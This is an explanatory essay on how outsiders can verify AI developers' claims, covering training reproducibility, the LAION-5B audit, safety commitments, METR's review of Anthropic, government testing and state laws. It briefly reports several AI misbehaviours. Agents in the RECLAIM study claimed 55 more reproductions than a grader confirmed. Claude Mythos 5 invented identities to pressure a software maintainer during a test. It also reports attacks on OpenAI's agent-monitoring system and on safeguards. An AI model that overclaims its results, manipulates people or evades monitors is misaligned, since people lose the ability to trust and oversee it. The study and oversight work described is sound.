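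Defenders of open weights can reply that most users don't need the training data. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers needs a model it can run there, and few hospitals could use 15 trillion tokens of text. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, open collaboration and safety research among the benefits of open weights. Developers also face legal risks if they publish their data, and some would probably release nothing if they had to release everything.

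Open weights let an outsider check much more than a closed model does, and a closed model is usually the fairest comparison. Weights are often more useful than training data for learning how a model behaves, because nobody can reliably predict behavior by reading the data. The Open Source Initiative accepts that weights may be enough where little is at stake, but not in fields such as health care and finance. Its objection is reasonable when the concern is how a model acquired a bias, because weights alone seldom explain that. A complete release, with the data and training code, would help.

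The definition has legal consequences in the EU. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, writing about a draft of the AI Act, feared that companies could avoid disclosure by putting an open license on an otherwise opaque model. The final law exempts developers of open models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. To qualify, developers must use a free and open-source license and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They still have to publish the summary of training data.

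The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1, and the standard estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so of the two, only DeepSeek-V3 is below that threshold. Unpaid checkers can test a model with open weights themselves, and they lose little from the exemption itself because the law never required developers to show that documentation to the public.

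## Rebuilding a model from a complete release

Open weights let outsiders test a finished model, but they still have to take the developer's word for most of how it was trained. A complete release adds the training data, the training code and enough records for someone else to repeat the training. If a second team follows the published recipe and gets much the same model, the developer's account of its data and methods is very probably accurate. Few outsiders can afford to do this with a large model, but the same files allow several much cheaper checks.

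### What a complete release contains

Besides the final weights, a second team needs:

- the exact training data, or instructions for rebuilding it, and the order in which the model saw it
- the code that filtered and cleaned the data
- the training code, with the versions of the software it depends on
- the settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters
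- the random seeds, including the one that set the starting parameters
- checkpoints saved during training
- the logs, including the loss at each step (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token)
- the evaluation code

Instructions for rebuilding a dataset can go out of date. Many image datasets are lists of web links, and the linked pictures disappear. Checkpoints that hold only the parameters aren't enough to resume training exactly. That also requires the running averages of earlier adjustments kept by the optimizer, the part of the software that adjusts the parameters.

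Complete releases are rare. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases on 24 of the transparency index's indicators, all related to training. The 14 releases it classed as reproducible scored 14 to 18, while the 27 open-weight ones scored 1 to 10. Some of that gap comes from the classification itself, which was based partly on whether data and code were available. Even among the reproducible releases, none reported train-test overlap fully enough to earn the point, and only three gave the mix of subjects in their data. An outsider who has the data can work out both, with some effort.

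### The current releases

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, has published its OLMo models this way since 2024. Its newest release, from November 30, 2026, is a set of five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the release includes the training data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The larger Olmo 3, from 2025, earned 17 of Ul Islam and Zaman's 24 points. That matched Olmo 2's total, but Olmo 3 lost the points for total computing power, the provider of that power, and the other models it depended on. Promised files can also arrive late. The model card for Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* lists the logs as "coming soon".

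Apertus is a Swiss public project led by two universities and the national supercomputing center. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's latest models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team released weights, checkpoints, code for every stage, and a list of datasets with their versions and licenses. The team states that readers can trace every claim in the report to released files. This is slightly overstated, because the team keeps the criteria for its manual safety tests private to avoid helping attackers. Anyone rebuilding the models would also have to download some of the images from their original web addresses. Some fine-tuning examples came from models such as Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6, whose own training data outsiders can't inspect.

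Marin, which began at Stanford and now belongs to the nonprofit Open Athena, publishes its work during training. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) explains that the team is documenting its largest run, a 535-billion-parameter model, on GitHub. Before the run finished, the team also published the loss it expected, so it can't quietly relax the target afterward. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave December 1 as the planned end of pretraining.

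Marin's weakness is that the information is scattered. When the team released a smaller model, Snowball, on October 29, Feuer wrote in *Post-Training in the Open* (2026) that everything needed to reproduce it was public on GitHub and Discord, a chat service. The full technical report was still to come. Anyone rebuilding Snowball that day would have had to piece the recipe together from code and discussion threads.

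Nvidia advertises its Nemotron models as having open weights, training data and recipes. Marcus accepts that description in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, which criticizes companies and newspapers for using the term "open source" loosely. But when Nvidia announced Nemotron 3 in December 2025, it promised to release only the data it had the right to redistribute. A team rebuilding the model would have to replace the rest, so it couldn't expect to match the original exactly.

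In the 2025 transparency index, IBM was the only company to release code for training and running its flagship model. Wan and colleagues gave it the points for letting outsiders access its data and for describing that data well enough to replicate. Those points don't mean anyone has rebuilt the model.

### How closely a rebuild can match

A rebuild can succeed to different degrees:

| What matches | How to compare | What a match supports |
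|---|---|---|
| The weights, exactly | Compare the files' hashes | The published recipe is complete and produced this model |
| The loss curves | Compare the loss at the same points in training, on the same text | The developer used this data and these settings, or very similar ones |
| The test scores | Run the same benchmarks on both models | The recipe produces a model about this good |

People who retrain Olmo 3 with Ai2's code and recipes can repeat the procedure but are very unlikely to get identical weights, although Wolfe writes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that they can reproduce every checkpoint exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding another 1 still gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. A large cluster adds up results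 from hundreds or thousands of chips, and the order can change with the number of chips, the network and the software. The differences are tiny at first but grow because each training step builds on the last.

Interruptions and upgrades during a real training run make an exact match even less likely. The longest stage of Apertus 70B's training ran in 65 separate segments because of failures and scheduling limits, and engineers upgraded the cluster's operating system and chip drivers during the project. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* describes averaging the weights of four variants to make the final 32-billion-parameter model. Three of the variants were trained on the same data in different orders, and a second team would also have to reproduce all four.

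Matching loss curves are therefore the best realistic goal. The second team can train a few small models with different seeds to see how much the loss varies by chance. The tolerance should be tight, because loss falls slowly as computing power increases. By a widely used 2020 estimate, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by only about 11%, so even a 1% difference in loss corresponds to roughly a fifth more computing power. Marin's earlier 129-billion-parameter run landed within 1% of the loss that the team had predicted publicly.

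Test scores are easier to compare but can mislead. Xu and colleagues found that their converted checkpoints scored worse than the originals because the conversion software had dropped a setting without warning. A second team that made the same mistake might wrongly conclude that its rebuild had failed.

Sometimes there are no released weights to compare a rebuilt model with. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives the recipes and results of 48 training runs, but the models were not cleared for release. Anyone who wants to examine them has to train them again.

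### What it costs, and what costs less

Pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, and the largest takes a week on 16 such machines. If a chip rents for $5 an hour, the smallest costs about $1,000 to pretrain and the largest about $110,000. Even the larger sum is below the estimated price of the most limited kind of paid audit.

Apertus 1.5 would cost much more to rebuild. Its continued pretraining, which started from the Apertus 1.0 models, took about 2 million chip-hours, or $4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Judging by the energy figures, pretraining the 1.0 models took four to five times as much compute, so rebuilding both generations would cost roughly $20 million. A second team would not have to pay for the experiments. The whole 1.5 project was allocated 9 million chip-hours, more than four times what the continued pretraining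 used.

#### Replaying a segment

A complete release lets anyone replay any segment of training between two checkpoints, which requires the developer's help when the training data is secret. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, comes with 386 full training states, most of them 40 billion tokens apart, and code that regenerates the data used at any step. Apertus 8B trained at about 5,000 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, replaying 40 billion tokens would take about 2,200 chip-hours and cost about $4,400 at $2 an hour.

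#### Training only the small versions

Before its 535-billion-parameter run, Marin trained four models of 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters to predict how the large model would behave. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), these took about 1% as much computing power as the final run. A skeptic could repeat the four small runs and check whether extrapolating from them gives the loss Marin reports for the large model. This would test the recipe and the forecast, but it could miss a problem that appears only at full size.

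#### Searching for benchmark questions

Anyone with the training data can search it for benchmark questions instead of inferring train-test overlap from the model's behavior. They look for passages that share many runs of words with the questions, then read a sample of the matches. The Apertus team searched its fine-tuning data for questions from 595 benchmarks. In one multilingual dataset, the software flagged 9,114 examples. The team read 100 of them and estimated that 71% of the flagged examples were translated benchmark questions. In another dataset, most of the flagged examples only resembled a benchmark's format. The team removed the flagged examples there too, accepting the loss of some good data. Outsiders can repeat the search with a stricter rule or a newer benchmark, though it would still miss thoroughly paraphrased questions.

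#### Tracing an answer to its source

Ai2's OlmoTrace tool finds long runs of words in a model's answer that also appear in its training data, and shows the documents they came from. A match shows that the model could have learned the phrase from that document, but not that the document caused the answer. Finding causes takes more work, but Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, had traced unwanted behavior to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes researchers who found that dialogue-heavy writing had an outsized influence on a model's social reasoning. Ai2 has an interest in publicizing such successes, but skeptics can check them with the same files.

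### Attempts at reproduction

#### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a paper about it, but not the training data or code. Within days Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public project to fill in the missing parts. It planned to train small models on R1's answers, as DeepSeek had done, then repeat R1's reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for correct answers. Finally, it would combine the methods to turn a base model into something like R1.

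The first part worked. By May the project had trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 350,000 checked solutions written by R1. The model scored 52.7% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's equivalent, and 52.8% against 52.4% on GPQA Diamond. It did worse on an easier mathematics test, at 89.0% against 93.5%. These results support DeepSeek's claim that a small model can learn to reason from R1's answers. They provide little evidence about how DeepSeek made R1, because the project used R1 to produce the training data.

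The reinforcement learning was harder to repeat from the paper. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied DeepSeek's published method to Qwen2.5-32B, which DeepSeek had also used. The trained model scored 30% on the same examination, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported. After adding four techniques of its own, the team reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's result was evidently achievable, but its paper seems to have left out important details.

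#### RECLAIM

AI agents may make such attempts much cheaper. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. For each paper, the researchers chose one central result in advance, set a tolerance and allowed up to 96 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. Each agent tried to reproduce each result once. A separate language model then used the logs and files to judge which results had been reproduced, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders.

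| What the paper's authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 33 | 15% |

Releasing code seems to help a lot. The strongest agent overall fell from 41% with everything available to 12% without code, a drop that would be unlikely by chance. When only the weights were missing, it fell to 27%, which could easily be chance.

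The agents confirmed 73 results in 400 attempts, at an average cost of $66 per success. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so lack of computing power was rarely the problem. More often, an agent wrote its own version of a method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper.

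An agent's confirmed success is good evidence for a paper's claim, but its failure is weak evidence against it. In 76 attempts the agent ran the right experiment and missed the target, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the agent, the hardware, chance or the original authors were responsible. They had no human attempts on the same papers for comparison, though an earlier effort by people, published in 2019, reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code. They also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the best agents available could probably do better. An agent's own report is unreliable, since the four agents claimed 128 successes, 55 more than the grader confirmed.

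### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

Outsiders can also find faults in open data that the people who collected it missed. In March 2022 LAION, a German nonprofit, released LAION-5B, a list of links to about 5.85 billion captioned images on the web. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Because anyone could search the list, an artist was able to find private medical photographs of herself in it that year.

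In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported a much more serious problem. He identified 3,226 entries that he suspected led to child sexual abuse material, and outside organizations confirmed more than 1,000 of them. Thiel used LAION's own safety scores to pick out likely entries, then had specialist services compare the images' digital fingerprints with those of known illegal material, so he didn't have to view the images. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed.

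Companies that scraped the same web for private datasets may well have collected some of the same images. Outsiders couldn't have run Thiel's search on those datasets, and the companies had no obligation to publish what they found. But a public list of links can also help people find illegal material. Now that the original list has been withdrawn, nobody can properly repeat the training of models that used it.

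### Why developers withhold their data

LAION was blamed for a problem that came to light because of its openness. Developers who publish more give critics more to work with, while closed developers can keep similar mistakes to themselves. The Apertus report, for instance, says the team had to discard its first training run of the 8-billion-parameter model, partly because the launch scripts had missed much of the English, mathematics and programming data.

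The legal risk is larger. Meta's 2023 paper on the first Llama model named its data sources, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. Authors who sued Meta that July cited the paper in their complaint. Meta's report on Llama 2, published the same month, named no sources. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit was the reason, but any lawyer could see that naming sources could help plaintiffs. Keeping sources secret doesn't fully protect a developer either. As Wan and colleagues note, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, though it had never published a list of its training data.

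Most complete releases come from organizations that don't depend on selling access to models, which is probably not a coincidence. Ai2 and Open Athena are nonprofits, and Apertus is a public project. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips people need to train their own models. AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies another complete release.

Marcus suspects that copyright is part of the reason large companies withhold their data. The Apertus team addressed this concern by using only openly available data, excluding material with restrictive licenses, and removing pages whose owners had opted out, even from older crawls. The team acknowledges that fully open models still perform worse than open-weight ones, though data is only one possible cause. If a developer believes its use of copyrighted work is lawful, secrecy mainly prevents the owners from testing that belief in court. Paris,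 Guo and Moon point out in *One of Silicon Valley’s Most Divisive Topics* that resolving such disputes depends mostly on whether the data is open, because membership inference may not be strong enough evidence.

Developers also argue that their choice and mixture of data is a trade secret. This objection is fair for a new model, since a rival could copy years of work in a few weeks, but much weaker for a model the company has already retired. Privacy and safety are better reasons for withholding particular files, such as personal records or material on weapons, than for withholding everything.

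A more practical objection is that hardly anyone could use the data. Paris and colleagues cite the argument that auditing a very large model may take more resources than any independent auditor has, even with full access. That is true of a full rebuild, but searching the data for a benchmark or a newspaper's articles takes far fewer resources. A developer that won't release its data could still host a search tool for it. A blogger could then look for her own posts without downloading trillions of words, though she would have to trust that the developer had indexed everything.

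## Checking statements about safety practice

A checker can use a complete release to confirm how a developer trained a model, but neither the release nor running the model will show whether staff tested it before launch, followed the company's safety framework or reported an incident. For that, the checker has to look for the records those actions would have left.

### From promise to record

1. Find the promise and save a dated copy.
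2. Work out what record would exist if the company had kept the promise, and who would hold it.
3. Find the record and compare its date and wording with the promise.
4. Ask the company about any gap, and write down what it answers and what it leaves out.

In July 2023, Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety testing of "all new significant model public releases". Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and opened it to free users within a week, without publishing a model card. When TechCrunch asked about the delay, Google said that the release was experimental and that a card would follow. It published the card in mid-April.

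The commitment made no exception for experiments, but it set no deadline either. "Kept late" is therefore a fairer verdict than "broken".

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had also promised to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in its risk assessments. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking that promise. Google then told TIME that it had given the model to the UK government's testers, but only after releasing it. A reader told only that the government had tested the model might have assumed that the tests came first. To check a claim of testing before release, a reader needs the dates of both the test and the release.

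### Where the records are

Old versions of a policy matter because a company can rewrite a promise to make it easier to keep. Anthropic's safety policy has a security standard, ASL-3, for models that could help people make certain weapons. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to protect against. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic's claim to meet its standard could be true, but readers needed the earlier version to see that the standard had become easier to meet. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many policy pages.

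Release dates and system cards are easy to compare, though companies can dispute which models need a card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model. It is harder to dispute whether a company met a deadline. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would issue a revised version within three months, but the revision didn't come out until August.

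A company's claim that it reports incidents is harder to check, because outsiders can't look up an incident the company kept quiet. Evidence of unreported incidents often comes later, from someone else. In July 2024, the New York Times revealed that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public.

A company sometimes corrects its earlier statements in later documents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and revised a previous risk rating because of it. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but anyone who had used the earlier rating had relied on mistaken information.

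Securities filings and sworn testimony deserve more weight than blog posts because false statements in them can bring legal penalties. A lawsuit's opening complaint is weaker evidence than either because it contains only one side's allegations. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleged in August 2025 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into one week. The Washington Post had reported much the same a year earlier, and OpenAI had denied cutting corners. If the allegation came from the newspaper, the complaint adds little. Internal emails or testimony that emerged during the case would add more.

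Regulators can demand evidence that outsiders never see. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the agency, testing showed that the detector was 53% accurate on general text. Few regulators have yet published comparable findings about how frontier developers manage risk.

Insiders can point to records outsiders didn't know existed. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this, then checked and confirmed that it had run such tests. A specific account like this gives a checker something to ask about, though one person's memory is weak evidence by itself.

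### Sixteen companies and eight commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on public evidence that it had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

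Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero because they had published nothing that met the rubric.

Wang and colleagues gave companies no points for a commitment if they had disclosed nothing about it. This is reasonable for a promise to publish something, because not publishing breaks the promise. But under the weights commitment, companies had promised only to invest in security, not to describe it publicly. A company with excellent security and no public statement about it would score zero, the same as one that had done nothing. The study is therefore only weak evidence that most of these companies broke the promise, though it is strong evidence that outsiders can't tell whether they did.

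The need for secrecy explains only some of companies' silence about security. A company could say how many employees can copy a model's weights, or whether an outside firm had tested its defenses, without giving thieves much help. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form others can verify.

### Reviewers who are admitted but not paid

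Companies never publish some of the most useful records, but they can show them to a reviewer without paying for the review. However, Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let third parties assess models even before release. The best-documented example of such an unpaid review is Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the donation-funded nonprofit.

METR can sometimes test a safety practice directly. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks in 2026 attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. An outsider who read that OpenAI monitors its agents would have had no way to find out how well it does so.

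#### What METR saw

METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and prepare for the next. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which included training metrics, computing power, forecasts for a future model and test scores for unreleased models.

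*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and had no access to them. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about that division, and outsiders can't check safety claims of this kind.

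#### What METR concluded

METR published its findings on November 5. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team wasn't unanimous.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score but not in METR's choice of method, and other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4.

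METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR gave this little weight, since a person who sets up an experiment in an hour still has to wait for it to run.

Press summaries dropped some of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said development was about twice as fast as a year earlier, but omitted that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks.

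#### The August report

In August, Anthropic claimed in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR could compare that statement with a private version of the report.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate was just under two and that it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private text that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

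METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the August report understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true. If progress had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate by a factor of about 1.8, which is "not yet twice". The sentence misled readers by turning an estimate close to the twofold threshold into a statement that Anthropic was below it. Only someone with the private version could have shown that the sentence was misleading.

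The next record was an amended prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed on November 10. In it, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The filing came five days after METR's reviews, which suggests that outside scrutiny may have contributed to the decision, although Anthropic could have reached it independently.

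#### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't check METR's central conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

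That reason is plausible, because describing what speeds up research at one laboratory could speed it up at others, which would make the problem under study worse. But the company that benefits from secrecy also decided what to redact. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

As a partial remedy, METR negotiated permission to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows that the missing evidence includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can therefore judge how much they are taking on trust, which they couldn't do if the deletions were unmarked.

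Two earlier assessments had different terms. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report for METR.

| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, 10 business days of testing | Could review and edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
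| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto publication or redact anything | No redactions; minor changes |
| Acceleration assessment, November | About 15 interviews and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

Anthropic could have suppressed the entire October review but removed nothing from it. In November it had narrower rights but removed most of the key evidence. A contract's terms are therefore a poor guide to how much is missing, and the reviewer's own statement about what the company changed is a better one.

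#### Money, credits and independence

METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an "unpaid agreement". It received free tokens but no money, which is its usual practice with AI companies. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used Anthropic's free tokens in the November assessment mostly to analyze data. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably manage without any one company's tokens, but it would have no substitute for that company's internal records.

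Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The announcement, made in October, also says that Anthropic had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices using equipment the company supplies. This access helps the evaluators find problems, but Anthropic can end it.

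*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and its social ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. In the November assessment, it disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

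Gyges is right about authority, as the canceled check of computing power shows, but the record gives less support to the suggestion that METR can't criticize its host. In May METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. METR later criticized the August report too. It also warned readers that it could lose access in future if it objected to redactions.

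### Government testers

Governments can pay for testing. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2024, the two governments' testers examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that publicly known techniques could get around most of the safeguards they tested.

Reports from AISI and CAISI give outsiders a second record to compare with a developer's system card. If a developer says that AISI tested a model, AISI can confirm it, and may reveal whether the developer acted on the results. In 2025, CAISI found that an attacker could take over a user's session with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. A claim like that is much easier to believe when the agency that found the flaws doesn't dispute it.

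A second record of an incident can also limit what a company leaves out of its report. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer during an AISI test. AISI had its own account of the test and said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

Neither agency can force a developer to hand over a model under these agreements, and they don't publish everything they find. They also have interests of their own. CAISI has published detailed criticism of Chinese models that compete with American products, such as DeepSeek's and Kimi, while its work with American companies depends on their cooperation. Its tests of open-weight models are easier to trust because others can repeat them.

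### Legal protection for outside researchers

An uninvited researcher can test some safety practices too. If a developer claims to act on reports of dangerous flaws, a researcher can submit a report and time the response. But finding a flaw may require breaking the terms of use, and the developer could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbor protects these researchers' accounts from suspension. Researchers need both because a company can stop a study by cutting off access, even if it never sues.

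US law provides only part of this. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. But the policy doesn't bind private companies, and research on bias or harmful advice may not count as security research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for such AI research, partly because it thought copyright law was not the main obstacle.

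Developers worry that criminals would pose as researchers, so Brundage and colleagues recommend narrow safe harbors that protect only people who follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a liability gap, where nobody would be answerable for harm the research caused. These conditions are sensible if an independent body applies them, but if the developer decides who counts as acting in good faith, its harshest critics will have the least protection.

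### What state laws let the public see

Until 2026, an American developer that broke a voluntary safety promise risked little beyond harm to its reputation. California's SB 53, which took effect that January, turned some of those promises into legal duties. It applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any important change and the reason for it within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties from January 1, 2027, when Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect.

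The laws send different information to different readers:

| Provision | Who receives the information | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California and New York) | Everyone | Compare it with what the company does and with earlier versions |
| Report on each new frontier model (California) | Everyone | Compare its date with the release date |
| Reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | The state | Nothing with the individual reports |
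| Summaries of risks from models used inside the company (California) | The state | Nothing |
| Annual independent audit (Illinois, from 2028) | The auditor sees the company's records | Check whatever findings become public |

In California, developers can redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so a regulator or court could later compare it with the public one.

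From 2027, California will also publish anonymous, combined information about incidents. An outsider can't match a total to a company, but can compare it with the number of incidents developers announced. A higher total would show that developers had reported some incidents to the state without announcing them publicly.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation. For the largest developers, the publicity and the demand for internal documents would probably hurt more than the fine.

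The law also protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. These protections matter to outsiders because employees can see records that the public can't. Auditors should also see some of these records under Illinois's SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits don't begin until 2028, so a company's claim before then that it complies with SB 315 isn't evidence of what an auditor would find.

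Members of the public can't enforce SB 53 themselves, but they can send evidence of a violation to California's attorney general. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged a violation in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group compared the system card with OpenAI's published framework and said the company had skipped safeguards against misaligned behavior that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

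The watchdog found the discrepancy using only two public documents. Settling it required deciding what OpenAI's sentence meant, and under SB 53 only the attorney general can take that question to court.
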